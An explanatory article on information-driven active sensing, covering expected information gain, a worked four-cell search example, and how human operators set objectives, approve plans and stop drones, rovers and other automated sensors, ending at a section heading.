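# Human operators in information-driven sensing: steering, answering and stopping automated sensors

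## How an information-driven sensor decides where to look, and where a person can step in

In active sensing, a system controls how it collects data, for example by moving, aiming or tuning a sensor. A drone does this when it turns its camera toward a patch of woodland, as does a sonar vehicle that circles an object on the seabed for a second view, or an automated microscope that picks the next spot to scan. Such a system is information-driven when it ranks possible measurements by how much each should reduce its uncertainty. To do this, it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown state of the world, called a belief, and updates it after every measurement.

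Most of these systems also have an operator, such as a pilot, analyst or scientist, who directs or supervises the sensing, but researchers developed the mathematics largely without considering that person. *Sensor management* (Hero and Cochran, 2011) surveys the engineering of sensors whose settings a computer can change during use, and lists human-in-the-loop systems among the related areas outside its scope. The omission is a little odd because, by the survey's own account, one of the first uses of the term "sensor management" was in military aircraft, where the scarce resource was the pilot's attention.

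### The sensing loop

An information-driven sensor repeats one cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It starts from its belief, $p(\theta)$, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world $\theta$ (the position of a missing hiker, say).
2. It lists the candidate measurements $\xi$ that it could make next, such as places to point, positions to fly to or instrument settings.
3. For each candidate it predicts the possible outcomes $y$ and their probabilities, using a sensor model $p(y \mid \theta, \xi)$ that describes how often the sensor gives each report in each state.
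4. It scores each candidate by the average reduction in uncertainty across those outcomes, and picks the candidate with the highest score.
5. It makes the measurement.
6. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The old probability of each state is multiplied by the probability of the actual outcome in that state, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

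The next cycle starts from the revised belief. If the target can move, the belief must first be updated for that movement. *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (Zhang, Liang and Liu, 2026) spreads the belief over nearby areas according to how the target is expected to move.

Prediction and scoring separate this cycle from ordinary data collection. In *Active Visual Perception*, a review of systems that control their own cameras, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) count a robot's sensing as active only when it chooses a movement partly for what the movement should reveal. Receiving new images along a fixed route is not enough. They also warn that a viewpoint with a high predicted value is no use if the robot cannot reach it.

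### Entropy and expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero when the system is certain. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely cells, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right cell.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the information gain of an outcome as the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the planner averages over the outcomes that its belief predicts. The result is the expected information gain, or EIG, an idea that *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley:

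$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\big[\, H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)] \,\big]$$

The same quantity has a second form, often easier to compute, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Houlsby and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\, H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)] \,\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the sensor's report is. The second measures how unpredictable the report would still be, because of sensor noise, to someone who knew the true state. A good measurement is therefore one whose result is hard to predict mainly because the true state is uncertain.

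*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) describes a robot that computes the expected information gain (EIG) of each candidate viewpoint and moves to the one with the highest EIG. In this calculation, the robot gives more weight to entropy in the parts of the map that matter to its task, so uncertainty about irrelevant areas has little effect on where it moves.

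The measure has two practical weaknesses. The first is that it can require a lot of computing. If a measurement has only a few possible outcomes, a planner can go through them one by one. With continuous outcomes, it generally has to simulate many outcomes and, for each of them, many states. Rainforth and colleagues report that, for most problems, eight times the computing cuts the mean squared error of the basic method to a quarter at best, though newer methods do better. The second weakness is that every predicted outcome comes from the system's own model. If the model is wrong about the sensor or the terrain, the scores are wrong too, and the formula does not reveal the error. Rainforth and colleagues concede that simple heuristics can work better where nobody can build an accurate model. An operator who knows something the model lacks is most useful in these cases.

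### A search over four cells

Suppose a target is in one of four cells, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of this belief is 1.85 bits. The sensor can look at one cell at a time. It gives a positive report with probability 0.9 if the target is in that cell, and a false alarm with probability 0.1 if the target is elsewhere.

For cell 1, the chance of a positive report is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the yes-or-no report has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Noise accounts for 0.47 bits of this, since the sensor errs one time in ten whether or not the target is in the cell. The remaining 0.51 bits is the expected information gain. The same calculation gives smaller gains for the other cells, so the system looks at cell 1.

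| Cell | Belief | Chance of a positive report | Expected gain (bits) | Belief after a positive report from cell 1 | Belief after a negative report from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.857 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.071 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.048 | 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 0.155 |

A positive report cuts the entropy to 0.80 bits, and a negative one only to 1.72. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the two reports (0.42 and 0.58), is 1.33 bits, again 0.51 below the starting entropy. After a negative report, the system looks at cell 2 next, with an expected reduction of 0.53 bits. After a positive report, it looks at cell 1 again, with an expected reduction of 0.28 bits.

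If that second look comes back negative, the two reports cancel exactly, the belief returns to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy rises from 0.80 back to 1.85 bits. EIG is never negative, but it is an average, so a single measurement can leave the system less certain than before. An operator watching the display would see a nearly confirmed target become uncertain again, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

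When error rates are equal in every cell, the rule always selects the cell most likely to contain the target, as it has so far. It can select a different cell when the sensor works better in some places than in others. If tree cover lowered the detection probability in cell 1 to 0.6, a look there would gain only 0.21 bits, and the system would start with cell 2 even though the target was still more likely to be in cell 1.

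Because the four probabilities must sum to 1, a report about one cell changes all of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their own grid search by treating each area as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a single false alarm doesn't shift probability across the whole grid. With their method, a positive report from cell 1 would raise that cell's probability to 0.857 and leave the others at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected gain from the first look is 0.51 bits with either method, since the report depends only on whether the target is in cell 1. Treating cells separately is also convenient when a sensor covers many at once. *Information-Theoretic Approach to Navigation for Efficient Detection and Classification of Underwater Objects* (2020), for example, scores a sonar measurement by adding up the gains from every cell it observes.

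### Planning further ahead, and learning from labels

The four-cell planner plans one measurement at a time. Engineers call this myopic planning, and it fails when an uninformative first move makes a much better second one possible, as when a drone has to climb before it can see over a ridge. The standard model for longer plans is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for each step. "Partially observable" means that the planner cannot observe the state directly and has to act on its belief about it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving a POMDP yields a policy, a rule that gives the best action for each belief the system might hold.

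Exact solutions are rarely practical. Hero and Cochran called the computational burden a formidable obstacle, and *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026), on sonar recognition, still gives it as the reason POMDP planners are hard to use in real time. Some searches avoid this problem. Hero and Cochran note that when a single stationary target is equally likely to be in any of several locations, and the reward shrinks as the search continues, the best policy is to score each location separately and look at the one with the highest score.

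In other cases designers fall back on one-step information gain, choosing each measurement for its immediate value. Hero and Cochran report a result by J. L. Williams and colleagues that gives this approach some mathematical support. If the measurements are independent of one another once the state is fixed, the greedy choice gains at least half as much information as the best multi-step plan. That rules out very poor results but still allows a large loss. Hero and Cochran say the loss from short-sighted planning is often significant, which leaves room for an operator who can see an obstacle ahead, such as a ridge.

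Active learning is the same idea in machine learning. A learner has many unlabeled examples and labels are expensive, so it picks the examples whose labels would be most informative. It ranks them by a score called the acquisition function. *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) treats the chosen input as the experiment's design and the label as its outcome, so EIG can serve as the score. The label may come from an instrument or a person.

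### Authority over sensing and its execution

The formulas don't specify who chooses the candidate measurements, the sensor model or the quantity worth learning about. Tummala and Hartmann (2026) offer a vocabulary for these choices in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*. They find no agreement across neuroscience and engineering on what makes sensing "active", and propose describing it in terms of three forms of control instead.

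Mechanistic control physically shapes the incoming signal, as when a drone flies around a bird to see it from several sides, or a radar antenna emits pulses and picks up the echoes. Strategic control adjusts the sensing in a closed loop, in response to the signal and the system's internal state, including its beliefs. The cycle of scoring, measuring and updating is a form of strategic control. Agentic control is the choice of how to sense in the first place, which depends on which sensing policies are available and who has the authority to choose among them.

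More sensors count as active under this scheme than under the test that Li and colleagues apply. Tummala and Hartmann count a radar that repeats the same sweep whatever it detects as active sensing, with mechanistic control but no strategic control, whereas Li and colleagues do not count a camera on a predetermined path as active. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both sides agree that such a sensor does not respond to what it finds.

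Tummala and Hartmann's concept of agentic control is useful to operators because it separates authority over sensing from its execution. In teleoperation, a person chooses every sensing action and a robot carries it out. Authority can also be shared over time, as when a robot navigates alone until it meets difficult terrain and then hands over to a person. It can also be shared by level, as when a person picks a site to inspect and the drone works out how to fly there and look. A robot that follows a trajectory someone else fixed beforehand has no authority over sensing. Information-driven systems usually share authority by level. A person decides what the system should try to find out and where the sensor may go, and the planner then picks each look.

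Experiments on human touch suggest that authority matters in its own right. In a shape-discrimination task that Tummala and Hartmann cite, participants did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. In a tactile maze, however, people who chose their own way did worse than people who followed a prescribed one. Exploring by touch is very different from operating a drone, so these results are weak evidence about how much authority an operator should have over a sensor, but they make it hard to assume that more is always better.

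### Where the operator can enter

An operator can enter the sensing loop at six points.

| Entry point | What the operator supplies | Example in the four-cell search |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should look for, and how much each goal counts | Cell 3 lies near a road, so the operator gives it more weight |
| Plan | Approval, rejection or editing of proposed measurements | The operator replaces the look at cell 1 with a look at cell 2 |
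| Observations | Reports that enter the belief as sensor data do | The operator has seen movement in cell 3 |
| Answers to queries | Replies to questions that the system selects | The system asks whether cells 1 and 2 can be ruled out |
| Guidance of an experiment | Scientific judgement that steers an instrument over many measurements | The cells are regions of a sample, and a scientist narrows the search to two |
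| Stopping | A pause, a veto or a takeover | The operator halts the sensor before it moves to cell 1 |

A new objective changes how the planner scores candidates, while a change of plan overrides the result without altering the scoring formula. Observations and answers both enter at the Bayesian update, but the operator volunteers observations and the system chooses which questions to ask. Someone who only answers questions may therefore contribute a lot of information and still have no authority over where the sensor looks. An operator guiding an experiment can affect every step, from the list of candidates to the model itself. Stopping the sensor interrupts the cycle regardless of the scores.

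### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is in the loop if the system needs the person's input to proceed, and on the loop if it proceeds by itself while the person watches and may intervene. The on-the-loop arrangement comes from supervisory control, which Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at MIT described in the 1970s for undersea robots. Under supervisory control, a machine with its own sensors, actuators and computer runs by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprogrammes it. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) already dealt with underwater search and with the remote control of sensors as well as manipulators.

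The phrases have a different history. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found "human in the loop" in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. It grew out of work on missile fire control, whose engineers wanted the person to behave as simply and predictably as an amplifier. The earliest "on the loop" they found was in a 2000 paper on touch-feedback devices, and it had nothing to do with monitoring. The monitoring sense first appears in their survey in 2011, in work on planning drone missions. "On the loop" has since merged with Sheridan's idea, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the on-the-loop approach as supervisory control.

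Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role by what happens if the person does nothing, which is a sharper test than the person's position relative to a loop. If no decision results, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If a decision results anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Two nearly identical screens can give the operator different roles. If a planner waits for approval before it looks at cell 1, the operator is in the loop. If it looks at cell 1 after ten seconds unless someone objects, the operator is on the loop, and the sensor moves even if the operator has stepped away.

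Baum and Laux also include people who are not watching at all. An operator who sets limits in advance, such as cells the drone may never enter, and revises them after seeing how it behaves is on the loop in what they call the anticipatory mode. One person can hold several of these roles in the same mission. An operator who approves every look without reading it is still in the loop, because the test does not measure the quality of oversight. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better.

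Others distrust the vocabulary altogether. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) argues that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to put more distance between people and systems they could once halt. The history in Anderson and Fort suggests that the older phrase, "in the loop", was never as reassuring as this implies. Engineers in the 1950s wanted people as safety monitors, but they also wanted to replace them with mechanical parts wherever feasible.

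Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the label "human in the loop" because it makes an automated decision system sound safe without specifying what the person does. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase conflates two kinds of loop. Someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information, usually without being expected to act on it. In a control loop, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators, so a person in the loop can change what happens next. Wilson and colleagues find no such return path in most decision systems that carry the label, such as those used in finance or healthcare.

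Wilson and colleagues' example of a real loop is Sheridan's 1978 drawing of a machine with sensors and actuators under a person's supervision. Information-driven sensing literally has that structure, but the machine can complete its loop without the operator. An operator who can see a live map of the four cell probabilities but cannot change the objective, the plan or the belief stays informed while the sensor selects where to look without their input. Wilson and colleagues accept that people and a machine form a genuine loop when the machine learns from their feedback, but point out that nobody designs such loops for oversight. An operator who answers every query from the system may still have no way to stop it.

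## Setting and changing what the system looks for

If an objective function contains only information gain, the sensor goes wherever its model is most uncertain, whether or not anyone needs the answer. In *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring*, Girdhar and Dudek (2015) saw this with Aqua, a swimming robot that they programmed to seek out unfamiliar sights. They wanted to study how it would interact with a fish, but they could not get a fish to cooperate and used a scuba diver instead. The diver at once became the robot's "singular source of curiosity". Aqua followed the diver and hovered overhead whenever the diver stopped.

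The robot's software sorts what the camera picks up into as many as 64 "topics", visual categories such as sand or coral that it learns along the way. It then gives each nearby patch $g$ of the scene a perplexity score:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}(g) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} \log P(z_i)\right)$$

$W$ is the number of visual features in the patch, $z_i$ is the topic of each feature, and $P(z_i)$ is that topic's share of everything on the robot's path so far. A patch containing only a topic with a share of 1/2 scores 2, and one containing only a topic with a share of 1/100 scores 100. The robot is more likely to move toward patches with high scores and less likely to return to places it has visited often. Perplexity measures how surprising something already in view is, and Girdhar and Dudek use it as a stand-in for information gain.

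The method works for mapping terrain. Girdhar and Dudek compared each robot's terrain labels with a person's on three overhead maps. After 80 steps, the perplexity-driven robot's labels shared 1.51, 1.20 and 1.05 times as much information with the person's as the next best method's labels did. By 320 steps, a robot that only avoided places it had already visited did equally well. In the sea, Aqua also kept returning to a coral head surrounded by sand, for the same reason that it followed the diver. A marine biologist would want the robot to return to the coral but not to follow the diver, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

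Brown (2008), in *The Value of Information in Multi-Objective Missions*, a thesis on drones that help guard buildings, describes information that has no value to a mission. Locating a target more precisely than the blast radius of the weapon aimed at it does not change the aim. A report that hostile forces are somewhere near a convoy's route may also change nothing, whereas a report of their numbers and weapons might change the route. Entropy falls in all these cases, whether or not the information affects a decision. Brown therefore values information by how much it should improve the decisions that follow, minus the cost of getting it.

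### Weighting the objective

Calculating that value exactly requires a list of every decision that might follow and the payoff of each, which few missions have. A cheaper remedy is to multiply each kind of information by a number that expresses how much the operator cares about it:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(\xi)$$

$G_i(\xi)$ is the expected gain from measurement $\xi$ about the $i$-th thing of interest, and $w_i$ is its weight. Risk, fuel and time can enter the same sum with negative weights.

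Suppose cell 4 in the four-cell search contains a cliff, so a hiker there would be in the most danger. The operator gives that cell a weight of 3 and leaves the others at 1.

| Cell | Expected gain (bits) | Weight | Score | Score after a negative report from cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

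The score of cell 4 rises from 0.21 to 0.63, above cell 1's 0.51, so the sensor looks there first. The expected information from the first look is 0.30 bits lower as a result. The system's belief does not change, and the probability for cell 4 is still 0.1. An operator who thinks the hiker is more likely than that to be at the cliff should report this as an observation, which changes the belief, instead of changing the weight.

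A weight is also weaker than an order to watch cell 4. If the first look is negative, a second look there would gain only 0.03 bits, or 0.09 after weighting, so the system moves on to cell 1.

### Weights that are wrong or out of date

Small errors in a weight often have no effect, but large ones can waste a lot of sensor time. Any weight below about 2.4 would have left the sensor looking at cell 1 first, so an operator who chose 2 would have seen no change. A weight of 20 would have sent the sensor back to cell 4 after a negative report, even though the chance of finding the hiker there had fallen to about 1.2%. Weights are even harder to choose when the terms have different units, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies a time penalty by 60 unless someone rescales its weight.

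A weight can also become outdated, because each measurement in this scheme updates the belief through Bayes' rule but leaves the weights unchanged. If the operator learns that a fence now closes off the cliff, the factor of 3 still applies until somebody removes it.

People also do not necessarily share the objective they have been given. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions and were told to maximize the value of the targets and minimize the time. The plans that did best on those two measures came from an interface that did not let people alter the weights. Participants who could alter them brought in their own concerns about risk and distance, and they gave their highest ratings to the interface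 with the most control. Their planning was worse if judged by the assigned objective, but they may have been pursuing a more sensible goal.

For warships, van Valkenburg-van Haarst, van Norden and Bolderheij (2008), in *Automatic Sensor Management*, propose deriving priorities from the mission itself. Their system estimates the risk $R$ that each nearby object poses, as a function $f$ of attributes such as position, speed and type. It then shifts one attribute at a time by its uncertainty $\sigma_i$ and recalculates the risk:

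$$\sigma_{R,i} = f(\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_i + \sigma_i, \ldots, \mu_n) - R$$

If the change exceeds a threshold, the system requests a sensor task to reduce that uncertainty. It therefore gives little attention to an unidentified boat that would be harmless whatever its type. The user has to set the thresholds, preferably in simulations before the mission. Van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues also suggest preparing solutions, called doctrines, for expected scenarios, so that the user can see which doctrine is active and switch to another. They present all this as a conceptual design.

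### Changing the objective during a mission

Clare and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether operators benefit from adjustable weights. They used OPS-USERS, a test bed in which one operator supervises four unmanned vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for moving targets and track them, and the armed drone can destroy hostile ones. The next section covers another experiment on the same test bed, which studied how often an operator should replan.

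The planner is decentralized. Each vehicle calculates which tasks would most improve its own plan and bids the size of the improvement. Neighboring vehicles compare bids, each task goes to the highest bidder, and the process repeats until no two vehicles claim the same task. The operator creates search tasks on a map, identifies targets, approves every weapon launch, and accepts, rejects or modifies the schedules the planner proposes, but cannot command vehicles individually.

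The original planner had a fixed objective: assign as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, while keeping the time between tasks short. Clare and colleagues replaced it with five quantities that the operator could switch on or off:

- the area covered;
- the operator's own search and loiter tasks;
- the tracking of known targets;
- the destruction of hostile targets;
- fuel efficiency.

A selected quantity had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destruction, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner could not schedule an attack that the operator had not asked for. Clare and colleagues offered no intermediate weights because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

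Thirty students and researchers took part, and only one had military experience. Ten used the fixed objective, ten could select one quantity at a time, and ten could select any combination. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes. Participants first had to cover as much area as possible, then search two specified quadrants, then track every known target, and finally destroy all hostile targets. For the first ten minutes of that mission, the rules forbade any attack.

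The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in a group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The groups did differ in how they worked:

| | Fixed objective | Single choice | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the objective per mission | not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
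| Replanning sessions with at least one change | not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Operators who broke the rules of engagement | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The multiple-choice group had better situational awareness. Clare and colleagues measured this by asking operators questions about the mission through a chat window and checking whether they relabeled unknown targets when intelligence about them arrived. Both groups with adjustable objectives relabeled targets more accurately than the group with the fixed one. The multiple-choice group also answered the chat questions most accurately, though one of the two comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Its members rated their performance and confidence higher than either other group. All three groups were about equally satisfied with the plans they received.

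Adjusting the weights did not seem to overload anyone. The groups were busy for similar amounts of time and gave similar ratings of how busy they felt. At two points in the mission with changing rules, the multiple-choice group answered chat messages faster than the fixed-objective group, which suggests they had some attention to spare.

The one clear advantage of single choice was that it suited a mission with one goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding new targets was the top priority, the single-choice group found more of them than either other group. When several goals mattered at once, its operators had to keep switching between them, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

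The three rule violators each destroyed a hostile target while attacks were forbidden, which required selecting destruction as the objective and then approving the launch. Clare and colleagues suspect that the large number of changes made mistakes more likely, but they could not rule out inexperience, poor training or poor design. If the interface had made no difference, all three violators would still have fallen into the same group about 9% of the time, so the pattern is at most weak evidence that the interface mattered.

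Clare and colleagues do not show whether the operators improved on what the system could achieve by itself or only corrected a poor default. The fixed planner could not respond to new rules, which biased the comparison against it. A fairer comparison would have used a planner that switched its own weights whenever the rules changed. All groups found more targets in the mission with changing rules, but it is unclear whether the new instructions guided the operators or just reminded them of their goals.

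The test bed is limited in what it can show about information-driven sensing because its simulated sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm, and its objective counted area and tasks instead of bits of information. The operators had trouble understanding the planner. One operator, who could choose any combination of objectives, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

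### Criteria set in advance: AEGIS on Mars

On Mars, nobody can adjust an objective in real time. A rover that finishes a drive may wait hours before scientists on Earth see its new surroundings and can tell it where to point its instruments. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), developed at NASA JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses that time. Scientists define a target profile beforehand, and the rover then selects targets by these steps:

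1. It takes a picture with its navigation camera, and the software traces the outlines of rocks.
2. It measures the size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance of each rock.
3. It discards targets that are unsafe or out of range.
4. It ranks the rest by how well they match the profile.
5. It points an instrument at the best match, such as ChemCam, which vaporizes a speck of rock with a laser and analyzes the light.

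AEGIS ranks rocks by how closely they match the profile the scientists asked for, not by information gain. Even a very familiar rock can therefore score well, and AEGIS would not target a diver unless the profile described one.

The results are good by that standard. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometers of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS on the Curiosity rover picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. According to NASA JPL, it did so above 86% of the time over its first four years of use, against less than 20% for blind pointing. The average number of laser shots per Martian day rose from 255 to 311 after AEGIS came into use. These comparisons show that AEGIS beats blind pointing, but not how it compares with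 scientists choosing from the same picture, or whether the scientists had asked for the right rocks.

AEGIS first ran on the Opportunity rover in 2010 and went into routine use on Curiosity in May 2016. NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* reported 54 uses with ChemCam by 2017. By May 11, 2026, the software had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, which has used it since 2022. During one 83-day campaign, Perseverance's team included it in 45 of 48 plans. The team has been able to adjust AEGIS's parameters since February 2023, so the profile can change from one plan to the next, though not while the rover is out of contact. The results also inform the team's decisions. In one case, AEGIS's measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, and the team drove on without using a sampling cycle there.

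### Learning the objective from experts

Geologists can describe the rock they want, but many experts find it much harder to write down how they trade one kind of information against another. Some researchers therefore infer the objective from the experts' choices. *Operational Value of Information* (Langheim, 2024), a thesis at the University of Wuppertal, does this for fighter pilots. It defines the operational value of information as the information's ability to meet the pilot's prioritized needs, and calculates that value in three stages.

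The first stage asks whether each measured quantity, such as a target's range or altitude, is accurate enough for a given task:

$$F_p = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{q_p - \mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

Here $q_p$ is the measurement's inaccuracy, $\mu$ is the average inaccuracy that pilots will accept, and $\sigma$ is the spread in their answers. The error function, erf, makes the formula an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, an inaccuracy of 0.5 scores 0.16, one of 0.4 scores 0.5, and one of 0.3 scores 0.84. Further precision soon adds almost nothing to the score. Entropy has no such ceiling. For a bell-shaped belief about position, halving the error is worth one bit, whether from ten kilometers to five or from ten meters to five. The curve therefore handles cases like Brown's overly precise target.

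The second stage averages these scores for each task, separately for the accuracy that pilots need ($F^N_t$) and the accuracy that they would like ($F^W_t$). It also scales them down if the sensor has detected only some of the aircraft in a group. The third stage adds up the tasks, with more weight for those of higher priority $P_t$:

$$V = \sum_t \left[(1-b)\,F^N_t + b\,F^W_t\right] e^{a P_t}$$

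Langheim set $b$ to 0.17, so that needs account for 83% of a task's value, and chose $a$ so that a task with priority 100 counts 2.25 times as much as one with priority 75.

To test the model, 21 people with air combat experience compared pairs of radar pictures of the same scene and said which they preferred. The model agreed with the majority on 93% of the 201 pairs, and on all 112 pairs where at least 18 of the 21 made the same choice. Langheim picked $a$ and $b$ using the same comparisons, which would normally inflate the agreement rate, but the effect is probably small here because even the worst combination of settings scored 0.89 on a measure that gave more weight to pairs with clear agreement.

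The larger uncertainty is how widely the model applies. Langheim tested it on four scenes from a single type of air-to-air mission. The model assigns no value to searching empty sky and does not account for information going out of date. The experts also judged pictures that a simulated radar had already produced, so the test does not show how well a radar would perform if it used the formula to choose where to look.

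An operator's corrections can also reveal the objective. Somers and Hollinger (2015), in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, developed a method for scientists who plan routes for underwater vehicles. The planner proposes a path $y$, the scientist improves it slightly to make $y'$, and the difference between the two updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \lambda\,[\phi(y') - \phi(y)]$$

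$\phi$ lists the path's features, such as total information and total risk, and $\lambda$ sets the size of each step. Suppose that the planner weights information at 1 and risk at −1. It proposes a path with 4 units of information and 3 of risk, and the scientist moves one point on the path, which reduces information to 3.5 units and risk to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight on information falls to 0.75 and the weight on risk to −2, so the next path will be more cautious. The scientist's change only has to improve the path, not make it the best possible.

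In the basic method, one careless edit can throw off the weights, even after many good edits. Somers and Hollinger therefore record the weights implied by every past edit. They fit a bell curve to these weights and use its center, or use the median when there are few edits. In simulations with a person editing the paths, they ran each version 20 times with 16 edits per run. The new version drifted less and learned the person's preferences in 10 to 15 edits.

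They then tried the method with a robotic vehicle on a California reservoir. After learning to favor deep, cold water, the vehicle followed a path whose ratio of depth to temperature had a magnitude of 2.48, against 2.45 for a path a person planned. A harder goal, with target values for both depth and temperature, gave 1.56 for the vehicle's path and 1.50 for the person's, although the learned ratio was 2.56. Deep water in the reservoir was usually cold, so no path could satisfy some combinations of weights. This also makes the trials a weak test, because quite different weights could produce similar paths. Somers and Hollinger say the method still needs testing on a range of experts.

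Edits have the advantage that operators make them anyway. A robot can also ask operators directly about their interests, as *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* proposes. A later section discusses how the robot should choose its questions.

### Spoken and written instructions

Since 2025, several groups have used large language models to turn ordinary instructions into objectives. The main difficulty is that people leave out details. An operator might tell a spacecraft to approach another slowly, circle it twice and back away to 50 meters, without saying how long each phase should take or which route to follow.

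*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) handles this by having the model fill in a form and leave blank whatever the operator did not specify. The form includes ranked priorities, hard constraints such as a fuel budget or a keep-out zone, and a sequence of maneuvers. Conventional planning software then fills in the blanks without altering the operator's entries, and checks that the resulting trajectory is safe and physically possible. Priorities only affect the choice among permitted plans, so misreading one cannot make a forbidden plan permissible, although misreading a constraint could.

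The best language models filled in the form exactly right for 98% of 300 computer-generated commands. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, was wrong 25% of the time, or 12% when a checking program prompted it to revise its answers. Real operators under pressure may well phrase their instructions less regularly than a program does.

Results for drones are similar. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) used dialogues from a general-purpose benchmark to test how well language models extract where a flight should go, when, and what it should look for. All eight models beat the best older method by at least 28.6 percentage points. Most also produced correctly formatted output more than 99% of the time, but a correctly formatted instruction can still name the wrong search area, which a format check would not detect.

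Flight tests provide less evidence about errors of this kind. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a real drone that followed a written instruction to search several regions within a time limit while avoiding no-fly zones. It found a victim and reported the position to the operator, but one successful flight cannot establish an error rate. In *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026), a language model steered a drone toward places where the requested object was likely to be. The drone completed every mission, in up to 36% less time than one that swept back and forth over the whole area. That figure reflects both how well the model understood the instruction and how well it guessed where to search.

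Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, measured their system's effect on operators. The system converts speech and marks drawn on a map into a structured request with a target, a priority, constraints and an area. It uses this request to write a plan for three drones and shows the operator a short summary, with the model's reasoning and the code available for inspection. The drones don't fly until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it, the system treats the reason as a high-priority constraint on the next plan.

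Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each tried four control methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials in total. Compared with traditional command-based control, the system improved the success rate by 7% and cut task completion time by about 64%. Operators' ratings of their own workload fell by 42.9%.

Ji and colleagues argue that operator confirmation completely removes the risk of the language model's errors reaching the drones. That is true only if the operator notices every error in the plan, but an operator sending two drones to a collapsed building may have only a few seconds to read it.

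## Reviewing the sensing plan, and how much one operator can attend to

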